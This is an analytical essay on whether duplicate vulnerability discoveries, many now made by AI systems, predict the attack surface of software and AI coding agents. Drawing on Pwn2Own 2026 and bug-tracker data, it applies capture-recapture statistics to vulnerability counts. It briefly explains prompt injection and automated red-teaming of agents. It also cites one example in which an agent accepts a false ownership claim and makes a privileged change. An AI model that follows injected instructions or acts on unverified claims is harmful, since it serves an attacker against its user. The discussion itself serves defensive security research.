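# Is the attack surface of AI deployments predictable from convergent adversarial search?

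## What would it mean for an attack surface to be predictable?

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could make a computer system do harm. Defenders explore it by adversarial search, trying inputs or hypotheses until something breaks, and then repair what broke. During 2026, AI systems took over much of this searching for both defenders and attackers, and software maintainers began to receive reports of the same flaw from several senders. Security researchers call it a collision, or a rediscovery, when two parties independently find the same flaw. Convergence is a broader term that also covers separate searches finding the same kind of flaw. If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may be few to find, and a defender might be able to predict where attacks will come.

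One example comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays security researchers for breaking into widely used products. Its Berlin edition of 14 to 16 May 2026 included coding agents, which are AI models that write code and run commands on a programmer's machine. The organiser's results, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), report that on the last day a team from Compass Security broke into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a flaw that an earlier contestant had used. Three other teams attacked Claude Code or the related Claude Desktop during the contest. All three succeeded, using bugs that someone already knew about. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), written by a researcher who took part in the disclosures, adds that every contestant questioned there had used a language model at some point in their work. Many had used a coding agent to find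 the bug.

Anthropic can conclude at least that keeping such a flaw quiet gains little time. Maintainers have traditionally relied on an embargo, a period in which finder and maintainer keep a flaw secret while a fix is prepared. Embargoes made sense when a second finder was unlikely to turn up soon. But a recent Linux networking flaw drew a second, independent report nine hours after the first, and *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) concludes from this that embargoes should be very short. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher named Anand who reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it, all within six weeks. Anand wondered how many others had found it and kept quiet. Several people can find the same flaw independently even when there are many flaws, as long as that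 particular one is easy to find.

A much stronger conclusion would be that Claude Code has few flaws left and that the next attackers will use the same kinds of attack. That claim needs much more support, and it helps to define first what is under attack.

### What there is to attack

An AI deployment is a model in use together with its instructions, tools, permissions and the ordinary software around it. The model turns text into more text. A program called the harness gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent, so that some of the text becomes commands, file edits or messages. Permissions limit what those actions can reach. The deployment also includes the servers that host the model and the databases it draws documents from. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex are harnesses. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats each pairing of a harness with a model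 as a separate target, because the same model can fail differently in a different harness.

Such a deployment can fail through an ordinary defect in code. Childs recorded that one team at Pwn2Own got into Chroma, a database that supplies documents to language models, by combining an integer overflow with a race condition. Both kinds of bug are far older than language models. Testers often look for them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for any that make it fail.

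The other kind of failure can occur without a bug in the code. The model does what it was built to do, but for the wrong person. The best-known route is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model follow the attacker instead of the user. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the agent and only alters a web page, file or tool output that the agent will read during a legitimate task. Mao and colleagues also count a direct form, in which the attacker is the user and works through a series of messages. In one of their examples, an agent accepts a claim of ownership and makes a privileged change without checking where the claim came from.

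Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to learn how it fails, and it covers both kinds of failure. In the automated version that Mao and colleagues describe, an attacking program writes an attack, runs it against the agent in a sealed environment, and uses the record of what the agent did to choose the next attack. A separate judge decides whether harm occurred.

The two kinds of failure overlap in practice. Trend Micro traced the weaknesses of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to developer tools that can do more than is safe when an agent uses them, and to agents that ask users to approve risks the users may be unable to judge. Neither problem is a mistake in one line of code or purely a matter of the model's behaviour.

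Most evidence about convergence comes from the first kind of failure, and mostly from AI systems attacking ordinary software rather than from attacks on AI systems. Open-source projects date and credit the reports they receive, so there is a public record of collisions. Linux kernel maintainers, for instance, see duplicate reports within days. The data on AI agents are newer and more limited. They come from a few contest entries and from experiments such as that of Mao and colleagues, who sorted the weaknesses they found into eight families. Collisions are also harder to establish for AI agents. Two people who crash a program at the same line have found the same flaw, but when an attack that once misled a model stops working, the weakness may be gone or the attack may just be poorly suited to the new situation, as Mao and colleagues point out.

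### Flaws and weakness classes

A flaw is one specific, fixable defect, such as a missing check in one function. A weakness class is a family of flaws that share a mechanism. Public catalogues number the two separately. For example, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a flaw that under certain conditions released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program or worse. In its advisory of 9 June, OpenSSL (2026) credited Wang Kenaz of the University of Illinois with reporting the flaw on 17 March, Guido Vranken of the security firm AISLE on 26 March and Aaron Grattafiori of Nvidia on 30 March. AISLE searches for flaws with an autonomous AI system; OpenSSL did not state in the advisory what the other two used. The flaw has its own number, CVE-2026-35188, and its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-35188* (2026), lists it under the class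 CWE-415, "Double Free". Repairing the flaw did not eliminate the class, which remains in OpenSSL and everywhere else that programmers manage memory by hand.

How much convergence one sees depends on whether one counts individual flaws or classes of flaw. Five teams attacked Codex at Pwn2Own. One failed, one used a bug that OpenAI already knew, and three brought new flaws. Trend Micro described the bugs as similar and the general idea behind them as already known. The attackers therefore converged strongly on a class of flaw, but hardly at all on individual flaws. The convergence by class also depends on who defines the classes. Childs labelled one of the new Codex flaws CWE-150, a failure to neutralise control sequences, and described another as abuse of "an external control", which is a different category in the catalogue. Two attackers are more likely to land in the same class when it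 is broad, but a defender then learns less from the match.

### Four things one might predict

Predicting an attack surface can mean predicting how many flaws exist, where they are, which ones somebody will find next, or which ones somebody will exploit. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

Nobody can observe how many flaws exist, so people count the ones that have been found. Hendrix and Faler (2026) noted in *Bugmageddon?* that publicly disclosed flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It is more likely that people searched much more than that the world's software became twice as faulty in a year. Anthropic (2026) alone had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and described these as only part of what its models had found.

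The location of flaws looks easier to predict. In April 2026 OpenSSL fixed two flaws in its code for CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages. In both, the program followed a pointer that led nowhere, and several groups had reported each one, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. Anyone who then predicted another such mistake in the CMS code would have been right. The June advisory contains one, which four parties reported separately between 20 April and 18 May. But the first of those reports came thirteen days after the April advisory went public. The advisory may have prompted the new finders to look there, in which case it helped make the prediction come true.

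Which flaw is found next depends on the searcher as well as the software. Google's analysis of vulnerability discovery, summarised by Kovacs (2026) in *Google*, found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. A forecast based on the flaws human researchers used to find would therefore get the mix wrong, even if the software had not changed.

For a flaw to be exploited, an attacker must want to use it as well as find it. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-35188 Details* explains that EPSS, a score security teams use, predicts how likely it is that someone will exploit a vulnerability in the wild. Docker's *CVE-2026-35188* gives a score of 0.00302, or about 0.3 per cent, for the double free that three parties reported within two weeks. The affected feature is off by default, and turning the fault into anything beyond a crash is difficult. By contrast, attackers' own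 AI agents found a flaw in MONAI Label in eleven minutes, by Amazon's account, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*. That flaw is now on the US government's list of exploited flaws, and there was no earlier collision among honest researchers to warn of it.

### From overlap to a repair list

The ambitious conclusion about Claude Code rests on a chain of five steps:

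1. The attackers work independently of one another.
2. They nevertheless find many of the same flaws.
3. The set of flaws must therefore be small.
4. Because the set is small, a defender can forecast what attackers will find next.
5. The flaws that many attackers find should therefore come first in the queue for repair.

Practitioners assert parts of this chain but seldom all of it. In a mailing-list discussion among open-source maintainers, a contributor signing as ROI AI wrote that duplicates, where they occur, are "a good signal for prioritization" (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026)). The same contributor doubted that duplicates were common, having sent about a dozen reports to one large project without hearing of any. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers no longer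 need to read about a flaw, since they can ask their own language model to find it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, and simple arithmetic shows why that step is appealing. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and two attackers each find 10 of them at random. On average, they will have 5 in common. If the program had 1,000 flaws and each attacker still found 10, the average overlap would be a tenth of a flaw, and even one shared flaw would be surprising. Five shared flaws therefore seem to be strong evidence for the smaller total.

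Now suppose that the program has 1,000 flaws, but 20 of them are far easier to find than the rest, and both attackers draw their 10 from those 20. The average overlap is 5 again, so it can't show whether the other 980 flaws exist.

The rival explanation is that similar searchers find the same easy part of a large set. Whether it applies depends on what "independent" means in the first step. Two teams that never communicate can still share a search bias, a tendency to find some flaws far more readily than other, equally real ones. The arithmetic requires that one team finding a flaw does not make the other team more likely to find it, and keeping the teams apart does not ensure that. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, made the point on a slide about duplicate reports: "More than one person run the same tools" (Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*).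 On the maintainers' mailing list, Jacob Bachmeyer advised colleagues to assume that a language model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, and concluded that flaws found this way should count as already public. Greg KH (2026) quoted his message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, along with the kernel's own experience of duplicates. Bachmeyer's advice about secrecy may be sound, but his assumption undercuts the first step of the chain, because people who ask the same model the same question are close to being one searcher.

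The second step is also uncertain. The security company Echo ran three models from different developers on the same three open-source projects, with the same harness and the same checks on the results. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that 121 distinct potential issues survived the checks. All three models found one of these, two models found 20, and each of the remaining 100 was found by only one model. Echo is a vendor and tested only three projects, but the result counts against the assumption that overlap is heavy. It also counts against a simple version of the rival explanation, on which any two language models should search in much the same way. By comparison, 6 of the 18 flaws in OpenSSL's June advisory were reported by more than one party.

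Even a small set would not establish the fourth step, because software changes. Three of the 18 OpenSSL flaws affect only version 3.6 or later, so no search of an older version could have revealed them. AI deployments change faster than encryption libraries. Trend Micro says that a contestant may spend weeks on an attack against Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, and then find that it fails on the latest version.

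If the set is small, a new kind of searcher should mostly turn up what others have already reported, but if earlier searchers shared a bias, it should find plenty that they missed. OpenSSL got such a searcher in AISLE's AI system, which found all twelve of the new flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, according to an AISLE post quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. People had audited the library about as heavily as any in existence and had certainly run out of easy finds, yet three of the twelve flaws dated from between 1998 and 2000, according to Fort.

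## How often do independent attackers find the same flaw?

Some flaws go undiscovered for decades and others are reported twice within hours, so working out what is typical requires a count over many flaws. Much of the interest in such counts came from a dispute over whether governments should keep flaws secret. Intelligence agencies stockpile zero-days, flaws with no public fix, to break into systems. Keeping them secret leaves an agency's own citizens exposed if a rival is likely to find the same flaws, but the agency can argue that secrecy does little harm if rivals rarely find them.

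### A private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a real stock of zero-days in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation. A private group whose products governments use, called BUSBY in the report to protect its identity, gave them records of 207 exploits it had collected between 2002 and 2016. Exploits are working attack programs built on one or more flaws. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone outside BUSBY had since found each flaw and made it public.

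To turn this into a rate, they imagined an owner who checks the stock at regular intervals and discards every exploit whose flaw has become public. An owner who checked once a year would discard 5.76 per cent of the stock in the median year. One who checked every 90 days would discard 0.87 per cent in the median 90-day period. If the owner never discarded anything, about 40 per cent of the stock would be public knowledge after 14 years.

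The 40 per cent includes the 3.9 per cent of exploits whose flaws BUSBY disclosed itself, for teaching or marketing or because it expected someone else to find them soon, so outsiders account for about 36 per cent. BUSBY also made most of its finds in 2008 or later, which left outsiders much less than 14 years to repeat them, so the 40 per cent is not the chance that someone finds a given flaw within 14 years.

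The yearly figure of 5.76 per cent is low even by the standard of RAND's own data. Ablon and Bogart separately estimated how long a flaw lasts before it becomes public, using the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and whose flaws were clearly either public or still secret. The average was 6.9 years, and a quarter of the flaws lasted no more than about 18 months. If flaws become public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means that 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5 per cent, of the secret flaws become public each year, which is more than twice the yearly figure.

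The gap probably has two causes. The stockpile calculation also includes exploits of uncertain status and exploits whose flaws disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, which enlarge the stockpile without adding collisions. And a median gives little weight to unusually bad years. The yearly losses had a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median itself.

### Public bug trackers

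In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted collisions in the databases that software makers use to track reported flaws. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7 per cent) had reports from at least two separate parties, and the rate varied widely between products.

| Software | Period | Flaws in the sample | Flaws with more than one reporter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
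| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. In the first version, published that July, the rates for Chrome and Firefox were about three percentage points higher, partly because the researchers had trusted the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database. Many of those duplicates were repeat reports from Google's own fuzzing system or from the same person. For the revision, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those reported by two different parties. "Independent" here means only that the finders were different, so one could still be Google's fuzzing system, and both could have used the same tool.

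For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of duplicate reports arrived within a month of the first report. But this method is bad at catching later duplicates, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is public. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may have a patch out in as little as seven days. A project that repairs flaws quickly will therefore record few duplicates, even if many people were about to find the same flaw.

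OpenSSL's low figure also reflects incomplete records. Two groups discovered the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one, so the count omits the best-known collision in the library's history.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' estimates differ most over short periods. Within three months of the first report, 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws had a second finder, while RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87 per cent. Herr and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the studies' different questions and methods, but they also thought RAND's figures were too low.

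One difference is that public trackers list flaws that someone found and was willing to report, while BUSBY's flaws were ones that a skilled team judged worth turning into an attack. That team may also have used methods that public bug hunters do not. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing and manual analysis often turn up different flaws.

Flaws that are easy to find should be reported by more than one person more often. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report flaws), give weak support for this. The most severe flaws drew duplicate reports 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent for the next two grades of severity. This supports the idea only if the most severe flaws are also harder to find.

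The studies also covered different finders. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's discoveries with those that anyone had published, so their data missed other people's unpublished discoveries. This is a serious problem for their conclusion, because the finders a government worries about are the ones who keep quiet. Measuring what share of a stock other people have found would require seeing everything those people hold.

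Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare their data with an adversary's stockpile but could not get one. They assumed that the flaws the public finds resemble those an adversary finds, which they admit is "a weak assumption". Their summary states that outsiders have discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile after a year, but they measured only the share that outsiders had both discovered and published, so the figure is a lower bound. The records remain secret, so nobody else can recheck them, and BUSBY had a commercial interest in a low figure.

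Public trackers also miss people who find flaws and don't report them. But they may overcount independent discoveries, because people who report separately have not always worked independently. Herr and colleagues mention two well-known researchers, and any attentive reader of their published work would have learned that Microsoft's malware scanner was a good place to look for flaws. Collision rates depend on who is searching and over what period, so neither 5.7 nor 12.7 per cent applies to software in general.

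### Duplicate reports in 2026

By 2026 many of the searchers were using AI. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier (Tarreau, 2026). Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said duplicates now came in daily, which had "never happened before". This should be read as a remark about the kernel's list, since duplicate discoveries had already happened in other software, as Heartbleed and the Android figures show.

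Other maintainers had similar experiences. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Clemens Lang of the Linux company Red Hat wrote that several independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, replied that the kernel gets such duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Because this window is so short, the maintainers are probably seeing only some of the duplicate discoveries.

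In Linux Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames the "enormous duplication" on different people "finding the same things with the same tools". He also complains that people on the list spend their time replying that the problem was fixed a week or a month ago. These late reports make as much work for maintainers as other duplicates, but they are weaker evidence of independent discovery because the reporter may have seen the fix.

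Douglas Bagnall, a developer of Samba, which lets other systems share files with Windows, estimated in May that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. The invalid reports, however, seemed to be "all invalid in their own ways". If duplicates arose merely because language models give everyone the same answers, one would expect the same false alarms to recur too. But this is one developer's impression, and maintainers have little reason to compare false alarms closely.

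The share of bugs reported more than once can differ from the share of reports that are duplicates. Suppose Samba has 30 valid bugs, and a third of them are reported twice and the rest once. That makes 40 reports. Half of them concern a bug that somebody else also reported, but only 10, a quarter of the total, arrive second and are marked as duplicates.

This matters for the doubts of ROI AI, who had heard of no duplicates among about a dozen reports to one project. If each report had a one-in-four chance of being a duplicate, the chance of having none among twelve would be only about 3 per cent. At the overall rate that Herr and colleagues measured, it would be about 24 per cent, so having no duplicates would not be surprising. However, the project had not called any of the reports invalid either, so it may not have answered, as overloaded maintainers often don't.

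The closest thing to a before-and-after count comes from OpenSSL. Of its 57 sampled flaws from 2014 to 2016, 2 had more than one recorded reporter, compared with 6 of 18 in the June 2026 advisory. One advisory is a small sample, and OpenSSL may credit second reporters more carefully than it used to. Still, the share rose almost tenfold, which is probably too much for more careful crediting alone to explain.

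### Five agents and thirteen apps

An experiment can record every search, whereas maintainers see only what people choose to send them. In *MOBILECYBENCH*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents attack 13 open-source Android apps. Each agent had two hours per run and could submit one exploit. The researchers replayed every successful exploit against the original app and against copies that each had one known flaw repaired. An exploit that worked on the original but failed on a repaired copy had used the flaw repaired in that copy. This is a stricter test of whether two attacks use the same flaw than a maintainer's reading of two reports.

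In 500 runs, the five agents found 19 distinct flaws. More than one agent found 12 of these (63 per cent), including 4 that all five found. Individual agents also tended to find the same flaws again. Each agent attempted every task twice, and in 44 cases both attempts succeeded and the researchers could identify the flaws. In 42 of those cases the flaws were the same both times, though the exploits varied a good deal.

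Sixty-three per cent is far above anything in the public trackers, and the design of the experiment partly explains why. An agent that may submit only one exploit has little reason to keep looking after finding one that works, so submissions concentrate on the easiest flaws. Three flaws in two of the apps accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Echo, which kept every issue that survived its checks, found far less overlap among its three models. The overlap also depends on what the attackers can see. The agents in the Android experiment found 17 distinct flaws in total with access to the apps' source code and 12 without it.

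Zhang and colleagues also had to allow for people outside the experiment finding the same flaws. While building and running it, they found 23 flaws that were not on the public record and reported them to the apps' maintainers, who confirmed 12. When a maintainer said someone else had already reported a flaw privately, the researchers still counted it among the 12 but did not claim to have found it first. They don't say how many such cases there were, so their disclosures can't be used to calculate a collision rate.

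### More searchers, more duplicates

The rates from 2026 look higher than those from 2017. Duplicates become more common whenever more people search, even if the supply of flaws stays the same, so the higher rates alone don't show that the supply is running low.

If a program has 1,000 flaws that are equally easy to find, and each searcher finds 10 of them at random, each searcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding any particular flaw. With *k* searchers, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.99^*k*, and the chance that exactly one does is *k* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*k*−1). The remaining probability is the chance of a collision, in which two or more searchers find it.

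| Searchers | Distinct flaws found | Flaws with two or more finders | Share of found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 96 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 395 | 89 | 22.6% |
| 100 | 634 | 264 | 41.7% |

Going from 10 searchers to 50 multiplies the collision rate by five, even though the program has the same flaws. Cutting the program to 200 flaws and keeping 10 searchers would have had nearly the same effect, with a rate of 21.5 per cent. A high collision rate alone therefore doesn't show whether there are few flaws or many searchers. A low rate is also ambiguous. Ablon and Bogart wrote that the small overlap in their data might mean that flaws are plentiful or very hard to find.

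The growth in kernel reports could by itself account for what Tarreau described. The kernel now gets five to ten reports a day, or roughly 50 a week, which is about 20 times the old rate of two or three. A duplicate needs a pair of reports, and 20 times as many reports make about 400 times as many pairs in any given period. A list that used to get one duplicate a year would now get about one a day, even if the kernel had not changed.

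Report volume also grew elsewhere. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Daniel Stenberg wrote that reports to curl were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Zhang and colleagues, citing the bounty platform HackerOne, write that reports more than doubled between February and late May 2026.

More searching may explain all or only part of the rise in duplicates, so the kernel and curl may or may not have fewer flaws than before. If everyone uses the same tools, as Torvalds complained, the duplicate rate will climb faster than in the table. Separating these causes would require knowing how many people searched and how much each of them found, but bug trackers list only the people who found something and reported it.

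## What does overlap say about how many flaws remain?

If two searchers provide complete lists of their findings, the overlap can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. For software, a flaw counts as marked if it is on the first searcher's list.

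### From overlap to a total

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. One search finds *n₁* of them, another finds *n₂*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If finding a flaw in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to turn up in the other, then flaws from the first list should make up the same share of the second list as they do of the whole program:

*m* / *n₂* = *n₁* / *N*

Solving for *N* gives what statisticians call the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

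*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* / *m*

If two attackers each find 10 flaws and have 5 in common, the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. But even if the program has 20 flaws, the overlap will not always be 5. Overlaps of 3 and 7 are equally likely, and they give estimates of 33 and 14, which average about 24. Small overlaps raise the estimate more than large ones lower it, so it tends to be too high. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

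In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

*N* = (*n₁* + 1) × (*n₂* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

In the 20-flaw example, the corrected estimates average exactly 20 over all possible overlaps. The correction matters little when the overlap is large. When the overlap is zero, it still gives an estimate, 120 in this case, but that estimate depends only on the lengths of the two lists.

### When the estimate goes wrong

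Both formulas require that the program stays the same between the searches, that someone matches the two lists correctly, that all flaws are equally easy to find, and that the searches are independent. Searches for software flaws can break all four conditions.

The estimate can be too high if maintainers repair flaws reported by the first searcher before the second search begins. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, the first search finds 20, and maintainers repair 10 of those. The second search then finds 15 of the remaining 30, including 5 that the first search also found. The estimate is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, although the program never had more than 40 flaws and now has 30.

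Errors in matching reports can make the estimate too high or too low. If two reports describe the same flaw and nobody notices, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. Treating two similar flaws as one has the opposite effect.

False reports raise the estimate if they never recur, because they lengthen a list without adding to the overlap. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem when a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that is never caught again. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured the effect while counting which parts of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis use which others, with a nearly complete index to check against. When one list is complete and only some entries on the other are correct, the estimate equals the true total divided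 by the share that are correct. In their study, 81.8 per cent of the links between files found by a simple text search were correct, so the estimate was 1.22 times the true number. If both lists contain false entries, the errors multiply. Two lists that are each 80 per cent correct, with no false report in common, give an estimate about 1.56 times the true number.

Unequal findability and search bias usually work in the other direction. Let *p* be a flaw's chance of turning up in the first search and *q* its chance in the second, and write *p̄* and *q̄* for the averages over all flaws. The lists will then have about *N* × *p̄* and *N* × *q̄* entries. The overlap will be about *N* × (*p̄* × *q̄* + *c*), where *c* is the covariance of *p* and *q*. It is positive when flaws that are easy for one search tend to be easy for the other. Putting these into the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives:

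estimate ≈ *N* / (1 + *c* / (*p̄* × *q̄*))

The estimate is right when *c* is zero, too low when *c* is positive, and too high when *c* is negative. If either of the two searches finds all flaws equally easily, *c* is zero.

The estimate can be far too low. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find and 900 are hard. Two searches each find an easy flaw half the time and a hard one 2 per cent of the time. Each search will list about 68 flaws, about 25 of which will be on both lists, and the estimate will be about 182. That is more than 800 too low, even though the searchers never communicated. If one had read the other's reports, the overlap would have been larger and the estimate even lower.

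Negative dependence is less common. In an earlier study of mathematics textbooks, Takamatsu's group looked for citations by label and by name. An author needs only one of these, so a citation found one way is less likely to be found the other way. This tends to raise the estimate, though the group had no true count to check it against. Dividing a program's code between two teams would raise the estimate in the same way.

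Language models find some flaws much more easily than others. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model found 10.7 per cent of the known defects in one reading of the code. If every defect had had that same chance of being found, the model would have found about 60 per cent in eight readings. It found 30 per cent, because it kept finding the same ones. Over the eight readings, it also flagged 16 per cent of correct code. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* describes a larger test, with 50 models and 25,000 trials, in which results again varied more than equal chances would allow.

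Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found in *MultiVulnBench* that models detect a much smaller share of the flaws in a file when the file contains many. Two model-based searches would then both miss a larger share in those files, and an estimate based on their overlap would be too low where the most flaws remain.

### Anthropic's two searches

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that produced two lists of vulnerabilities from the same software. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they coordinated through a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that worked separately, each assigned to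 a particular part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinating swarm found 266. Both found only 12 of the same ones, so together they found 275 different vulnerabilities. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 21 × 266 / 12, or about 465, and Chapman's version gives about 451. By these estimates, between 175 and 190 vulnerabilities remain undiscovered.

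The estimate of 465 assumes that the swarm found the same share of all the flaws as it did of the separate agents' 21 finds. It found 12 of those 21, or 57 per cent, and its 266 finds are 57 per cent of 465. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to look only in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's finds were elsewhere, so the 21 finds can't show how thorough the swarm was outside the core directories.

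The swarm found about 133 vulnerabilities within the core directories. The estimated total is 21 × 133 / 12, or about 233, and Chapman's version gives about 226. A total near 230 would leave roughly 90 undiscovered in the area that both searches covered. Because the test has only 21 cases, the swarm's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 76 per cent, which would put the total between about 175 and 365.

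That range accounts for chance but not for dependence between the two lists, which came from the same model. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would differ. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for a branch of the code. If Mythos Preview finds certain flaws easily and can't recognise others, both searches will have found the easy ones and missed the rest. The three numbers in the formula would be the same even if there were 1,000 more vulnerabilities of a kind the model can't recognise.

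An estimate of the total based on overlap depends greatly on the searcher. A swarm running a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 41 vulnerabilities in these projects. Two lists from that model might well have overlapped heavily, giving a low estimate of the total for the same software.

According to Anthropic, the swarm found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which also fits poorly with a total of 465. If all 465 had been equally easy to find, the rate should have fallen by more than half by the time the swarm had found 266. The constant rate suggests that many more remained, although the agents also built tools and specialised as they went, which may have kept the rate up.

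Some errors could make the estimate too high instead. The reviewing agent may have accepted some false reports, and specialisation may have led the swarm away from flaws that the separate agents found easily. Even so, the shared model is a good reason to suspect that 230 is too low.

### Repeated runs of one model

Running the same model many times gives a direct check on such estimates. Paina, Müller and colleagues (*PROBE*, 2026) had AI agents look for bugs of all kinds, not just security flaws, in 20 code repositories. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ten times. A run produced 2,636 distinct findings on average, and 57 per cent of these also appeared in any given other run. The overlap between two such runs implies a total of about 4,600 findings (2,636 / 0.57).

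The ten runs together produced 7,472 findings. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the formula estimated about 12,300 findings from two runs, but five runs produced 15,233. Some of these findings were false, but the formula should predict the number of distinct findings whether or not they are true, and its estimate was too low for both models.

Paina and colleagues then tried to fit statistical models to the number of runs in which each finding appeared. A model that assumed a fixed pool of findings, each equally likely to appear in a run, estimated Luna's total at 7,577, only slightly above the number already found. It fitted very badly, and the last five runs had added almost 1,800 new findings, with no sign that they were about to run out. A model with a fixed pool and unequal chances also failed. The model that fitted had a core of recurring findings and an unlimited supply of rare ones. Since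 a repository can't contain infinitely many bugs, the researchers infer that false reports must pile up if the runs continue.

Their data also include 2,457 bugs that were in the code at the start and that human maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An average Luna run found 7.6 per cent of these. If Luna found the same share of all the other bugs, its 2,636 findings imply a total of about 35,000 bugs.

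Comparing Luna's findings with those from another Luna run therefore gives an estimate of 4,600 bugs, while comparing them with the maintainers' fixes gives 35,000. The higher estimate may be too high, because Luna's list includes false reports and maintainers may seldom fix the kinds of bug Luna finds most easily. But the nearly eightfold difference shows that the choice of second searcher can affect the estimate far more than the choice between the Lincoln–Petersen and Chapman formulas.

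### A lower bound from duplicate reports

Bug trackers rarely provide two complete lists, but they can show how many people reported each flaw. The statistician Anne Chao devised a lower bound that needs only these counts:

total ≥ *S* + *f₁*² / (2 × *f₂*)

Here *S* is the number of different flaws reported, *f₁* is the number reported exactly once, and *f₂* is the number reported exactly twice. In a made-up case modelled on Samba, 20 flaws have one report each and 10 have two. The bound is 30 + 400 / 20 = 50, so at least 20 flaws remain unreported.

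To derive the formula, suppose that reports of a flaw arrive independently and that their expected number is λ. The chance of no reports is e^(−λ), of one is λe^(−λ), and of two is λ²e^(−λ)/2. If λ is the same for every flaw, the expected number of unreported flaws is exactly *f₁*² / (2 × *f₂*), with *f₁* and *f₂* at their expected values. If λ varies, the expected number is at least that large, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

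Unlike the two-list estimate, Chao's bound therefore remains valid when some flaws are easier to find than others, but it can then be far below the true number. A thousand flaws that nobody can find with current tools would change neither *f₁* nor *f₂*, so the bound would still be 50.

False reports are more damaging, because the formula squares the number of flaws reported only once. If 10 of the 20 such flaws were not real, the correct bound would be 20 + 100 / 20 = 25. Samba's invalid reports, which one developer thought were all different, would inflate the bound in this way if a maintainer mistook them for valid ones.

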